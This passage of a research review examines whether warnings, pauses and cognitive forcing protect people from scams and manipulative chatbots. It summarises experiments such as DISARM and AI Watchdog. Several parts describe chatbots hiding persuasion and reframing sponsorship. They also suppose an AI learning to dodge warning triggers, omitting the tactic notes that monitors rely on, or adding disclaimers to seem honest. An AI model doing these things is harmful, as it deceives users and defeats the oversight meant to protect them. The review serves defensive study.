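Warnings can affect whether people notice manipulation separately from whether they resist it. In the shopping experiment, warnings and labels roughly doubled people's accuracy in identifying the promoted books, from 17.9% to 35.1%, but had little effect on their choices. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, one kind of warning during a chat cut compliance from 71.7% to 53.7% without making people report more manipulation.

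Smith and colleagues found a milder version of this gap. DISARM lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations, but lowered their intention to follow its advice by only 0.52. A person who learns that a chatbot has a hidden aim cannot tell from that alone whether a particular piece of advice is bad, or what to do instead. Someone with no other source of advice may prefer a biased answer to none.

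Research on misinformation has found a similar problem with inoculation, which teaches people about manipulative techniques before they encounter them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies, with 7,286 participants, in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people recognise the technique but did not help them tell true claims from false ones unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

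Questionnaires can also exaggerate how well people resist. A person who has just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may not want to admit that it changed their mind. Wood and Quinn described the same fear of looking gullible, although here it would lead people to report less agreement. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment included a real decision about which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation, but they averaged it with four opinion questions. Choices like those in the shopping experiment are better evidence, since a person who follows the advice can't appear to have resisted it.

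### Whether a warning keeps people talking

A warning could do harm by making people feel safe enough to continue. Smith and colleagues use the term "protective honeypot" for an interface that points out manipulation but implies that it is safe to keep talking. Their experiment could not test this idea because participants had to send at least seven messages. The safest response to a manipulative chatbot may be to close it, but a system that measures success only by how well people argue would not count that as a success.

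Rauchfleisch and Jungherr let people leave after two of a possible six rounds of conversation. Those who knew the chatbot's aim stayed slightly longer, averaging 3.4 messages against 3.0 in the group with no disclosure, perhaps because they wanted to argue. This fits the worry about extra exposure, but they still moved only half as far towards the chatbot's position as the other group, so the exposure did not cancel out the benefit of disclosure. Of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure card, only five left the study while it was on the screen. But participants usually have to finish a study to be paid, so people outside an experiment might leave much more readily.

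The flattery warnings had a small effect in the opposite direction, making people 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations less inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

Some people may also take a warning as evidence that the AI is honest. In an exploratory study, *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (August 2026) asked 52 people to rate short texts about finance, medicine and AI, some of which carried a disclaimer. One participant said the disclaimer made them more confident in the information because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. The disclaimer's placement did not significantly affect how much people thought it had influenced them.

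This is weak evidence. The claim about honesty comes from a few written comments, and the study does not compare trust in texts with and without a disclaimer. Its measure of influence is also doubtful. People who saw no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.23 to 3.40 from people who saw one.

In the experiments with manipulative chatbots, people had the opposite reaction. Using DISARM, for example, lowered ratings of the chatbot's sincerity from 4.5 to 2.9 out of 7. This may be because a disclaimer that an answer may be incomplete makes a chatbot sound modest, while a notice that it is hiding its purpose is an accusation. If modest disclaimers do increase trust, a manipulative AI could add them deliberately.

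### An AI that adapts to the warnings

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave their chatbot no information about which disclosure a person had seen. This made the comparison fair, but a company that wanted to manipulate people would have no reason to withhold that information from its AI. The AI could then learn which tactics trigger a warning and switch to others, or persuade the user that the warning is mistaken.

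The DISARM chatbot was unusually easy to resist because it was instructed to back off when a person objected and to stop using any tactic after three attempts. If the warnings led people to object more often, they also reduced the pressure those people faced. Some of the 12-point difference might then have come from the chatbot backing off rather than from people's better judgement, and a more persistent manipulator could have narrowed it.

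The chatbots in the shopping experiment showed signs of adapting. When books carried a "Sponsored" label, the chatbots sometimes presented the sponsorship as evidence of quality. In a condition with no labels or warning, Salvi and colleagues told the chatbots to hide their attempts to persuade. People's accuracy in identifying the promoted books fell to 9.5%, but only 40.7% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% when the chatbots persuaded openly. To avoid notice, the chatbots tailored their pitches less to the individual and described the other books more fully.

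Concealment therefore made the chatbots less persuasive. When a chatbot merely listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. Open persuasion raised that share, but concealing the persuasion eliminated about 60% of the increase. A warning system might thus reduce manipulation even without catching it, if the risk of detection made an AI hold back. But the remaining influence would be harder to notice.

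An AI could also interfere with the source of the warning. DISARM depends on the chatbot writing down its tactic and aim before it replies, and a manipulative system could leave them out. A company could publish a harmless purpose for its chatbot while giving it a different one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be legally binding and open to audit.

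## Whether pauses and required reflection protect people

A warning gives people a reason to doubt a message, but they may click past it without thinking. To prevent this, designers sometimes add a pause, either by blocking the next step for a set time or by making the person answer a question first.

### The argument for slowing down

The case for such pauses rests on four claims:

1. People believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious.
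2. Deceivers create urgency and strong emotion, which leave little room for suspicion.
3. People who judge quickly rely on outward signs of trustworthiness, which a deceiver can fake.
4. People who have more time use it to check.

If all four are true, a pause should reduce the number of people who fall for a deception.

The idea that people believe by default comes from communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory. According to the theory, people accept statements without weighing each one and start to doubt only after a trigger, such as a contradiction, an obvious motive to lie or a warning from someone else. This habit usually serves them well because most statements are honest.

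The claim about quick judgement comes from dual-process psychology, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, effortful thinking (System 2). *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) explains that people rarely use System 2 because it takes effort and System 1 handles most daily decisions well. It adds that quick judgement isn't always worse, since part of an expert's skill is recognising familiar patterns. An experienced letting agent, for example, might spot a fake listing at a glance.

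Some evidence supports each claim. The Diplomacy players caught only about a fifth of the lies in the two test games, although they knew others would lie. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial with 6,474 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one 20-minute conversation. Both results fit a habit of believing, but the lies may instead have been hard to spot, and the chatbot's advice may have been good.

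The evidence on urgency is mixed. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) surveyed 91 people, of whom 37 had come across a suspicious job offer and 16 had paid money. Urgency was more strongly linked to paying than any other signal it examined. The sample is very small, and people who lost money may be more likely to remember the pressure.

A deadline can also make people suspicious. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people explained their reactions to AI-written phishing emails. When they cited urgency as a reason to trust or doubt an email, it was a reason for trust in 52.4% of comments and for doubt in 47.6%. One person asked, "Why must this be urgent? why the pressure?" People reacted more favourably to promises of a reward or favour, with 75.8% of such comments positive.

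The best support for the claim about trust cues comes from *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), which measured how long people looked at each part of an email. In 94 cases, someone fell for a phishing email because they trusted the sender, but the person had spent more than two seconds reading the sender's details in only ten of those cases. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) describes an experiment in which people were worst at detecting phishing emails that appealed to authority.

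Many people can recognize the signs of phishing but don't check for them. After the email experiment, the researchers revealed which messages were phishing and asked 102 participants to circle the suspicious parts. They found something suspicious in all but 25 of 408 cases. This suggests that a second look could help, although people find faults more easily when they already know an email is fake.

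### Time, thought and new information

A pause can give a person time, get them to think, or lead them to new information. Suppose a bank holds the student's deposit overnight. If she spends the evening watching television, she has only gained time. If she rereads the landlord's messages and notices that he has avoided every question about a viewing, she has thought harder about what she already knew. If she rings the letting agency he named and learns that it doesn't manage the flat, she has new information.

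Two experiments on news headlines show what happens when people have less time:

| | Sultan and colleagues | Shevchenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 760 | 110 |
| Setting | One online session with 32 headlines | Three headlines a day on their phones for two weeks |
| Limit | 6 seconds to read and judge | 7 seconds to read, unlimited time to judge |
| False headlines | People believed more of them | People rated them 0.22 points more accurate on a five-point scale |
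| True headlines | People believed fewer of them | No significant change |

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) showed each participant an equal mix of true and false headlines. Participants judged 72.7% of headlines correctly without a time limit and 69.6% with one, a difference of about one headline in 32.

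They also measured discernment separately from a general tendency to answer "true" or "false". On their scale, a discernment score of 0 means a person can't tell true from false. The average was 1.44 without the time limit and 1.17 with it. People in both groups leaned towards answering "false", and the limit did not reliably change this. Rushing made people less discerning but not more trusting overall, so giving them enough time should help them recognize honest messages as well as deceptive ones.

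Truth-default theory predicts the opposite of this lean towards "false" in ordinary conversation. However, these participants were asked about the accuracy of every headline, which is a trigger for suspicion. A student reading a listing has no such prompt unless there is a warning.

The six-second limit was mild, because people in a pilot study without a limit typically took 6.9 seconds. A tighter limit might have done more harm. But most people decided within seconds even without a limit. The experiment shows that taking away time people want does harm, but it does not show whether adding time they have not asked for helps.

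In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) had an AI insert false claims into some newly published headlines. Limiting people's reading time narrowed the gap between their ratings of true and false news by about a quarter. Unlimited time to judge afterwards did not make up for the hurried reading. If the same is true of scams, a message should stay visible during a pause so that the person can reread it.

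Time had a fairly weak influence in that experiment. Having heard a story before raised its rating by 1.08 points, almost five times the effect of the reading limit on false news. The limit slightly changed how people rated false news, but it had no significant effect on whether they said they would share a story.

Sultan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Bago and colleagues, in which people first judged headlines within seven seconds while doing a distracting mental task. They could then revise their answers with no deadline or distraction. The revised answers were more accurate, mainly because people believed fewer false headlines. The second attempt gave people both more time and their full attention, so the result can't show which helped.

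All of these experiments used headlines, and nobody was trying to win the participants' trust or frighten them. Fear of losing a flat might last much longer than a pause of a few seconds. The student also can't use general knowledge to judge a landlord, as readers often can to judge the news.

Thinking may help mainly by prompting people to look for evidence. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (2026) tested short prompts that encouraged police professionals reading about a case to focus on the evidence or look for facts that would prove them wrong. Neither approach directly reduced bias in how they evaluated the case, but both made their proposed next steps more objective. By analogy, asking the student what would prove the landlord was lying might leave her trust in him unchanged but lead her to ring the agency.

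Fact-checks also seem to work best when they follow the claim. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), people saw fact-checks before, during or after reading headlines. A week later, those who had seen them during or after reading believed false headlines less than people who had seen none. Fact-checks shown beforehand did not significantly affect this belief. Fact-checks confirming true headlines increased belief in them, most of all when shown afterwards.

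Checking could protect people more than waiting does. Suppose a bank holds 100 students' payments to fake landlords overnight, 20 of the students ring the real letting agency, and 18 of those discover the fraud. If the other 80 only think again and improve by three percentage points, as in the headline experiment, two or three more avoid the fraud. The bank might then protect more people by telling them whom to ring than by extending the hold. A check also helps an honest landlord, because the student can confirm the details and pay.

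### How cognitive forcing works

Cognitive forcing is meant to make people use a pause to think. The idea comes partly from medicine, where a doctor might have to complete a checklist or explicitly rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues tested it on people working with an AI adviser. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

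Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a note when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs. One showed the suggestion only if the person clicked a button. Another asked for the person's own answer first, then let them change it after seeing the AI's. The third made people wait 30 seconds, with a message that the AI was processing the image. Buçinca and colleagues hoped that people would form their own answer during the wait and compare it with the AI's.

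| Result | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the wrong ingredient the AI had named | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both parts right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately did far worse than people without an AI. When people chose which ingredient to remove, forcing recovered a little under half of that loss. But over all the questions, the forcing designs did no better than immediate suggestions. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose the correct ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with forcing. That difference may be due to chance, but we would expect it if forcing made people reject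 some good advice as well as bad.

Whether forcing does more good than harm depends on how often the advice is bad. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time instead of 25%, and forcing had the same effects, forcing would prevent about ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions and cause about 48. It would then be worthwhile only if following bad advice did roughly five times as much harm as rejecting good advice. That is plausible when someone is deciding whether to pay a fraudulent deposit, but not when they are choosing between two similar hotels.

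People also liked the most effective designs least. They found the forcing designs more complex than the immediate suggestions, and those who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. So when people install a tool for themselves, their ratings aren't a reliable sign of whether it protects them, and they may even switch it off because of the friction that protects them.

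Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing may widen the gap between people who enjoy effortful thinking and those who don't. When the AI was wrong, the share who got both parts of the task right rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking. Among those who don't, it rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But on the simpler task of choosing what to remove, both groups improved by a similar amount, from 8% to 29% for the first group and from 9% to 26% for the second.

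The experiment found no significant differences between the three forcing designs. It therefore can't show whether a wait works as well as making people commit to an answer, or whether the wait alone would have helped in a larger test.

### Why forcing sometimes fails

Later results are mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with the help of a biased AI. Three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of the AI's bias, particularly among people less inclined to effortful thinking.

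One likely reason is that the error was harder to see. In the meal experiment, the ingredient the AI missed was visible in the photograph, and people without an AI found it about half the time. A biased estimate of a patient's risk may look reasonable even after long thought, and the student faces the same problem with a fake landlord who tells a convincing story.

The effort of checking matters too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 participants in which an AI's explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This suggests the bank should give the student a verified phone number instead of asking her to think carefully.

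Another approach gives people only part of an explanation, so they must work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when given partial explanations than when given none, but complete explanations worked better. They also cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people judged arguments better when an AI framed its explanations as questions than when it told them its reasoning.

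Forcing may even backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that it can increase people's tendency to defer to a machine.

Changing how a system words its advice is a milder way to leave the decision with people. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to choose between medical and police help in mental health emergencies. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a feature of the situation, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without it.

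This supports using a flag to raise a question, at least when the detector is wrong. But if people can easily set aside a mistaken flag, a correct one may also have little effect, and a scam warning has to change the decisions of people who would otherwise pay.

### The AI Watchdog experiment

In August 2026, Poonsiriwong and colleagues reported a direct test of forcing against manipulation. They randomly divided the 150 people who used their manipulative chatbot into five groups of 30. After each of the chatbot's ten scripted manipulations, the person made a choice, such as which hotel to book or whether to accept a suggestion. Compliance was the share of these choices that matched what the chatbot was pushing for.

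One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on the chatbot's five manipulative patterns before the chat, and one of them also had to write an example. The other two groups instead saw warnings during the chat, in which the animated dog named the suspected pattern and asked a question about the chatbot's latest reply. One of these groups could dismiss each warning, while the other had to type a response before the chat would continue.

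| Group | Compliance | Manipulative replies that participants spotted and marked |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing before the chat | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning reliably reduced compliance compared with no help (*p* = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons), although Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the warning with a required reply would work best. The effect was clearest in the hotel choice. Half the people without help chose the hotel that the chatbot favoured, which cost more and had lower ratings, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissable warnings.

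Compliance was 9.3 percentage points higher with the required reply than with the dismissable warning, but this does not show that requiring a reply is worse. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 20 points, so the two might be about equally effective, or the required reply might be much worse. Compared with no help, the required reply lowered compliance by 8.7 points, with an interval from about zero to 18, so it may well have helped. An experiment would need about 75 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point gap between the two warnings.

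The briefings may also have worked. Compliance was about 12 points lower with them, but the difference was not quite significant after correction (*p* = 0.073). With only 30 people per group, the experiment is too small to rank the four kinds of help.

The required reply was also a demanding form of forcing. People in that group had to respond to an average of nearly 13 warnings in 28 exchanges, including about four on replies scripted to be neutral. The system set no minimum length and did not check their answers, so some may have typed a few words just to get past the warning. Because the experiment tested repeated interruptions, it provides little evidence about the effect of a single question before a large payment.

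Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing a reply may have used up attention people needed to judge the chatbot's message. People might also have talked themselves into accepting the advice while explaining their reaction to it. The experiment measured neither attention nor reasoning, so both explanations are guesses.

Few people spotted the manipulation without help. The main planned measure was the share of manipulative replies that people marked, and 80% of participants marked none. No kind of help significantly increased that share. People who saw dismissable warnings might have become more careful without recalling why, or might have felt that marking a reply was pointless when a warning had already flagged it.

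Differences between the patterns were also large, although Poonsiriwong and colleagues treat them as exploratory. Across all groups, people followed 77.0% of suggestions that came with flattery but 29.3% of those that favoured a brand. In the brand choices, people could compare two named options, and the hotels had public ratings, while flattery gave them nothing similar to check. This fits the view that friction helps most when it leads people to compare a suggestion with outside evidence, but the choices also differed in other ways.

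The experiment does not show how people who saw warnings treated good advice. It measured compliance only for choices that followed a planned manipulation, so people may have become more discerning or just more reluctant to accept any suggestion. They also had little to lose, because nobody had to pay for or stay in the hotel.

### Slow answers from an AI

An AI system can create a pause without showing a warning by taking longer to answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chatbot for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a friend. The chatbot waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before it began each answer.

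The delay had no detectable effect on how many prompts people wrote or how often they copied the model's text. Every group got answers from the same model, but people with longer waits rated them as more thoughtful (6.09 and 6.11 out of 7) than people who waited two seconds did (5.76).

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only five described using the time productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next question. About 9% said they had changed how they worked, which included putting more into each prompt and double-checking answers.

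A wait that gives people nothing to do may make an AI seem more careful than it is. Ratings of trust did not change significantly, but a manipulative chatbot could still pause before recommending a bad investment to make the advice look considered. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment served a better purpose because it let people work on the same photograph before they saw the answer. But the message that the AI was "processing the image" might have led some people to expect a better answer.

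To protect someone, a pause should therefore make clear who is supposed to do the thinking. If the screen reads "Checking this landlord" and the software then finds nothing wrong, the student could feel reassured, whereas a prompt to ring the agency does not imply that anyone has already checked.

### Warnings that block an action

The evidence for a pause at the moment of action is more encouraging in computer security. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues on "attractors", warning designs meant to make real risks harder to ignore. Designs that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision.

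Whether people make an informed decision is a better measure than whether they refuse, since an informed person can still go ahead. A system that scared everyone away from honest offers would not score well on this measure. But the ratio alone does not show how many people the warnings helped, because a rise from 5% to 15% and a rise from 30% to 90% are both threefold increases.

This result and the AI Watchdog experiment need not conflict. A computer user about to do something risky faces one clear decision and may find the relevant evidence in the warning. The people planning a trip had to respond repeatedly to doubts about the chatbot's wording, often over choices that mattered little. Blocking could suit the first situation better than the second, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this.

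A block also has to stop the action that causes the harm. If the listing site stops the student from replying for a minute, the scammer can wait, but if her bank stops the payment, he gets nothing until she approves it. He may still use the time to persuade her to approve it.

### Which pauses deserve a trial

So far, the evidence favours a short warning that appears beside the suspicious message and lets the person continue. Only one small experiment compared such a warning directly with a required reply, so designers have reason to start with the warning but not to rule out requiring a reply. A required step makes most sense just before an action that is hard to undo, such as paying a deposit, and should lead to an independent check.

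A proper test for the student's situation would show people a mix of real and fake listings and randomly assign them to one of four conditions before they pay: no delay, a delay with nothing to do, a question they must answer, or an independently verified phone number to ring. Comparing the groups would separate the effects of time, thought and new information, which most existing experiments combine. Counting the genuine flats that people turned down would show how much business honest landlords lose.

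None of the experiments above tested whether it helps to consult another person. A friend would bring a fresh view, might know about rental scams, and would not be under the same pressure. But a friend who hears only the student's version could find the landlord just as convincing. The experiments also didn't test how long a pause needs to be. The right length may depend on the check, since ringing an agency takes a few minutes during office hours, but at night a student might have to wait until morning.

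## What false, repeated and badly timed warnings cost

Most of the experiments described so far gave people warnings during a single session. A scam detector on a phone or a listing site would have to keep working for years, and over that time people may stop noticing its warnings, stop believing them, or begin to doubt honest messages as well.

### Habituation

People pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, an effect called habituation. The usual explanation is that the brain stores a model of the warning the first time it appears and automatically compares later ones with it. If they match, the person relies on the memory instead of looking closely at the new warning.

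In *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy* (2014), Anderson, Vance and colleagues observed habituation with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply as people saw the same images again, and it fell further for security warnings than for pictures of ordinary software. The researchers concluded that people habituate because of how the brain works, not because they are lazy or careless.

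In a longer study in 2018, *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking where they looked. Each day the participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the others appeared with a symbol, a red background, or an animation that made them jiggle or grow.

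People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day, but only 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Attention faded more slowly for the warnings whose appearance changed.

People who look at a warning less might still obey it, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones. Before each installation, an app store the researchers had built showed a screen listing the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they had to refuse, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. They saw fewer than five of these screens a day on average.

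At the start, students rejected 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% among students whose screens always looked the same and 76% among those whose screens kept changing. Changing the appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

Habituation may not explain the whole decline. About 63% of the screens listed only harmless permissions, so the students learned that most screens needed no action. Nothing bad happened to their phones after a forbidden installation, either. But both groups had these experiences, so the gap between the groups is better evidence of habituation than the decline is. The experiment also can't show whether people eventually get used to warnings that keep changing.

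Data from web browsers suggest a similar problem on a much larger scale. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. Among warnings about a website's security certificate, people were most likely to ignore the most common type. Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of fatigue. But honest sites often have badly configured certificates, so people may have ignored the warning because they had learned that it was usually wrong.

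In the same data, people continued past only about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. Both browsers have redesigned their warnings since then, so the exact figures are out of date.

### Warnings that resemble other notifications

People can habituate to a warning they have never seen if it looks like something they see all the time. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019) with 600 people who sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, people had to click "continue" on a notification about their score. A fake browser security message replaced this notification after the first picture for some people and after the fifteenth for others, who had already dismissed 14 notifications.

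The people who had dismissed the notifications paid less attention to the security message and were less likely to take the safe option. The size of the effect depended on how closely the message resembled the notifications. The researchers tested whether tiredness explained the effect by showing some people a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message, and concluded that it did not.

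Phones give people plenty of practice at dismissing notifications. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of 40,191 Android users, who received an average of 26 notifications a day. A later paper, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and an fMRI experiment on this habit. It found that giving a security warning a distinctive look, or a different way to respond, made people less likely to treat it like an ordinary notification.

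If a listing site shows its scam warning in the same grey box as "You have a new message", a student looking for a flat may dismiss the first scam warning she ever receives out of habit. A distinctive design, such as a red panel, should help, but probably only while the site reserves it for scams. If the panel also advertises premium membership, she will learn to dismiss it too.

### Warnings that interrupt

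A warning that appears while someone is busy competes with the task for their attention, an effect psychologists call dual-task interference. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) interrupted people's memory tasks with a security message and found much less activity in the medial temporal lobe, a brain area involved in recalling facts. The larger the drop, the more often people disregarded the message. When the message came immediately after the task, activity was about the same as when people had nothing else to do.

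The researchers then varied the timing of a browser warning in an online experiment. According to BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, 87% of people disregarded the warning when it appeared while they were transferring a confirmation code. Sophos' *Why people ignore security alerts up to 87% of the time* (2016) reports that 22% disregarded it when they were waiting for a page to load. Other good times to show the warning were after people had watched a video or finished using a website.

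The 87% figure matters for fraud because scammers often ask victims to pass on a confirmation code. A victim who is busy copying the code will have trouble taking in a warning about it.

Jenkins and colleagues recommend waiting for a quiet moment mainly for messages that are important but not urgent, such as reminders to update software. A bank has to warn the student before her deposit is gone, but it could let her finish typing the account number and show the warning before she confirms the payment.

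Interruptions can also annoy people. Indiana University's *Fear as a Complex Emotion* (2025) summarises a study of phone security notifications, which made people both afraid and irritated. People tended to follow the advice if they were more afraid than irritated, and to reject it if they were more irritated. The balance depended on what they were doing at the time. A busy person might therefore heed a frightening warning, but if it turns out to be false, the next one may only irritate them.

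### False alarms and misplaced trust in silence

When a detector raises no flag, people may assume that a message is safe. Researchers who study alarms in cockpits and factories therefore measure two kinds of trust: how readily people act on an alarm, and how far they relax when there isn't one. One might expect false alarms to weaken only the first kind of trust and missed dangers only the second.

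In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students perform a tracking task while an automated aid watched for system failures. Misses seemed only to make the students rely less on the aid when it was silent. False alarms had that effect too, but they also made the students respond less readily to alarms, and they hurt overall performance more than misses did. This may be because people notice false alarms more easily than misses and conclude that the whole system is poor.

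The experiments described earlier, with student pilots and with industrial-style alarms, gave opposite results on whether false alarms or missed warnings are worse. The answer probably depends on how many false alarms there are and how easily people can check them. A pilot can look at the traffic display, but the student can't see whether a landlord is lying. Raising the threshold for a warning is the most direct way to reduce false alarms, but it means missing more scams.

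When a fraud detector gives no warning, it would be useful for people to have some doubt that they are safe. A student who does not expect the detector to catch every scam has a reason to check the landlord herself.

An unflagged message is more reassuring when the detector has high recall, meaning that it catches most deceptive messages. In the example at the start of this reference, only one of the 87 unflagged messages (1.1%) was deceptive, compared with 5% of all messages, so the lack of a flag was fairly reassuring. Of the 980 messages that CTRL-D, the Diplomacy detector, left unflagged, 6.2% were lies, compared with 8% of all messages, so the lack of a flag was only weak evidence of honesty.

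There is evidence that people read too much into the absence of a warning. In a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of news headlines. Those who saw warnings on some of the false headlines rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than did people who saw no warnings at all. The researchers call this the implied truth effect.

They also tested a remedy in a second experiment, which asked people what they would share. Marking some of the true headlines as verified eliminated the effect. With those marks, people could see that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines. A listing site could similarly mark landlords whose ownership it has confirmed and label the rest "not checked".

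Using a detector may also make people more confident in general. People who used Adnan and colleagues' scam detector reported more trust in such tools and more confidence in themselves afterwards than before. The study had no comparison group, and its questions did not measure whether people became less careful with unflagged messages.

### How to measure doubt about honest messages

Signal detection theory separates better discernment from general doubt with two measures, sensitivity and bias.

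Let *H* be the share of deceptive messages that people doubt, and *F* the share of honest messages that they doubt. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(70%) is 0.52 and *z*(30%) is −0.52. Then

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity measures how well people tell honest messages from deceptive ones. It is 0 when they doubt both equally often. Bias is positive when people generally lean toward believing messages and negative when they lean toward doubting them.

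Suppose that without a warning, people doubt 50 of 100 lies and 30 of 100 honest messages, which gives a sensitivity of 0 − (−0.52) = 0.52. The table compares two warnings that have the same effect on lies.

| | No warning | Warning that spreads doubt | Warning that improves discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies believed (of 100) | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Honest messages believed (of 100) | 70 | 50 | 70 |
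| Sensitivity | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.05 |
| Bias | 0.26 | −0.26 | 0 |

The first warning cuts belief in both lies and honest messages by 20 points. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, stays at 0.52, so the warning only makes people more inclined to disbelieve messages. The second warning doubles sensitivity without changing belief in honest messages.

An experiment that tested only deceptive messages, as the DISARM experiment did, would give both warnings the same score. The difference between the warnings matters most when deception is rare. If 50 of 1,000 messages were lies, the warning that spreads doubt would stop people believing ten lies and 190 honest messages.

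Alerting people to manipulation may not make them more distrustful in general. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 33 misinformation experiments with 37,075 people, in which teaching people about manipulative techniques improved their discernment without making them distrust everything. Orchinik and Rand found no reliable fall in general trust in AI after their warning about political persuasion.

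A further risk is that a detector that comments on particular messages can be wrong about them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a test of tools that monitor information as people receive it. The tools could make people better at telling true from false without measurably increasing their mental effort. But when a tool was wrong, it could turn people away from accurate information.

### What people do with a lie-detection algorithm

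Two recent experiments measured how people respond to correct and mistaken verdicts. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), people wrote one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and could earn £2 if a reader believed the false one. The researchers trained an algorithm on the statements, and it classified 67% of them correctly as true or false.

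Another 2,040 people each read one statement and judged whether it was true, earning 50p if they were right. They knew that half the statements were lies and that calling a statement a lie could cost its writer a bonus. A quarter had no algorithm, and a quarter saw its verdict automatically. The rest could ask for the verdict for 5p, but half of these were then told it was unavailable.

The counts, sensitivity and bias in the table follow from the accusation and accuracy rates that von Schenk and colleagues published.

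| | Lies called lies (of 255) | True statements called lies (of 255) | Correct judgements | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 40 | 58 | 46.5% | −0.26 | 0.88 |
| Verdict available on request | 83 | 79 | 50.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Verdict unavailable when requested | 55 | 63 | 48.4% | −0.10 | 0.74 |
| Verdict shown automatically | 94 | 61 | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Algorithm alone | 206 | 120 | 66.9% | 0.94 | −0.40 |

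Without the algorithm, people called only 19% of statements lies, even though they knew that 50% were. They also did no better than chance at telling lies from true statements. This fits truth-default theory, although people may also have been reluctant to cost a writer money on a guess.

When people saw the verdict automatically, they caught 54 more lies and falsely accused only three more writers, so they mostly got better at telling lies from truth. But the sample is too small to rule out an increase in false accusations of eight or nine percentage points.

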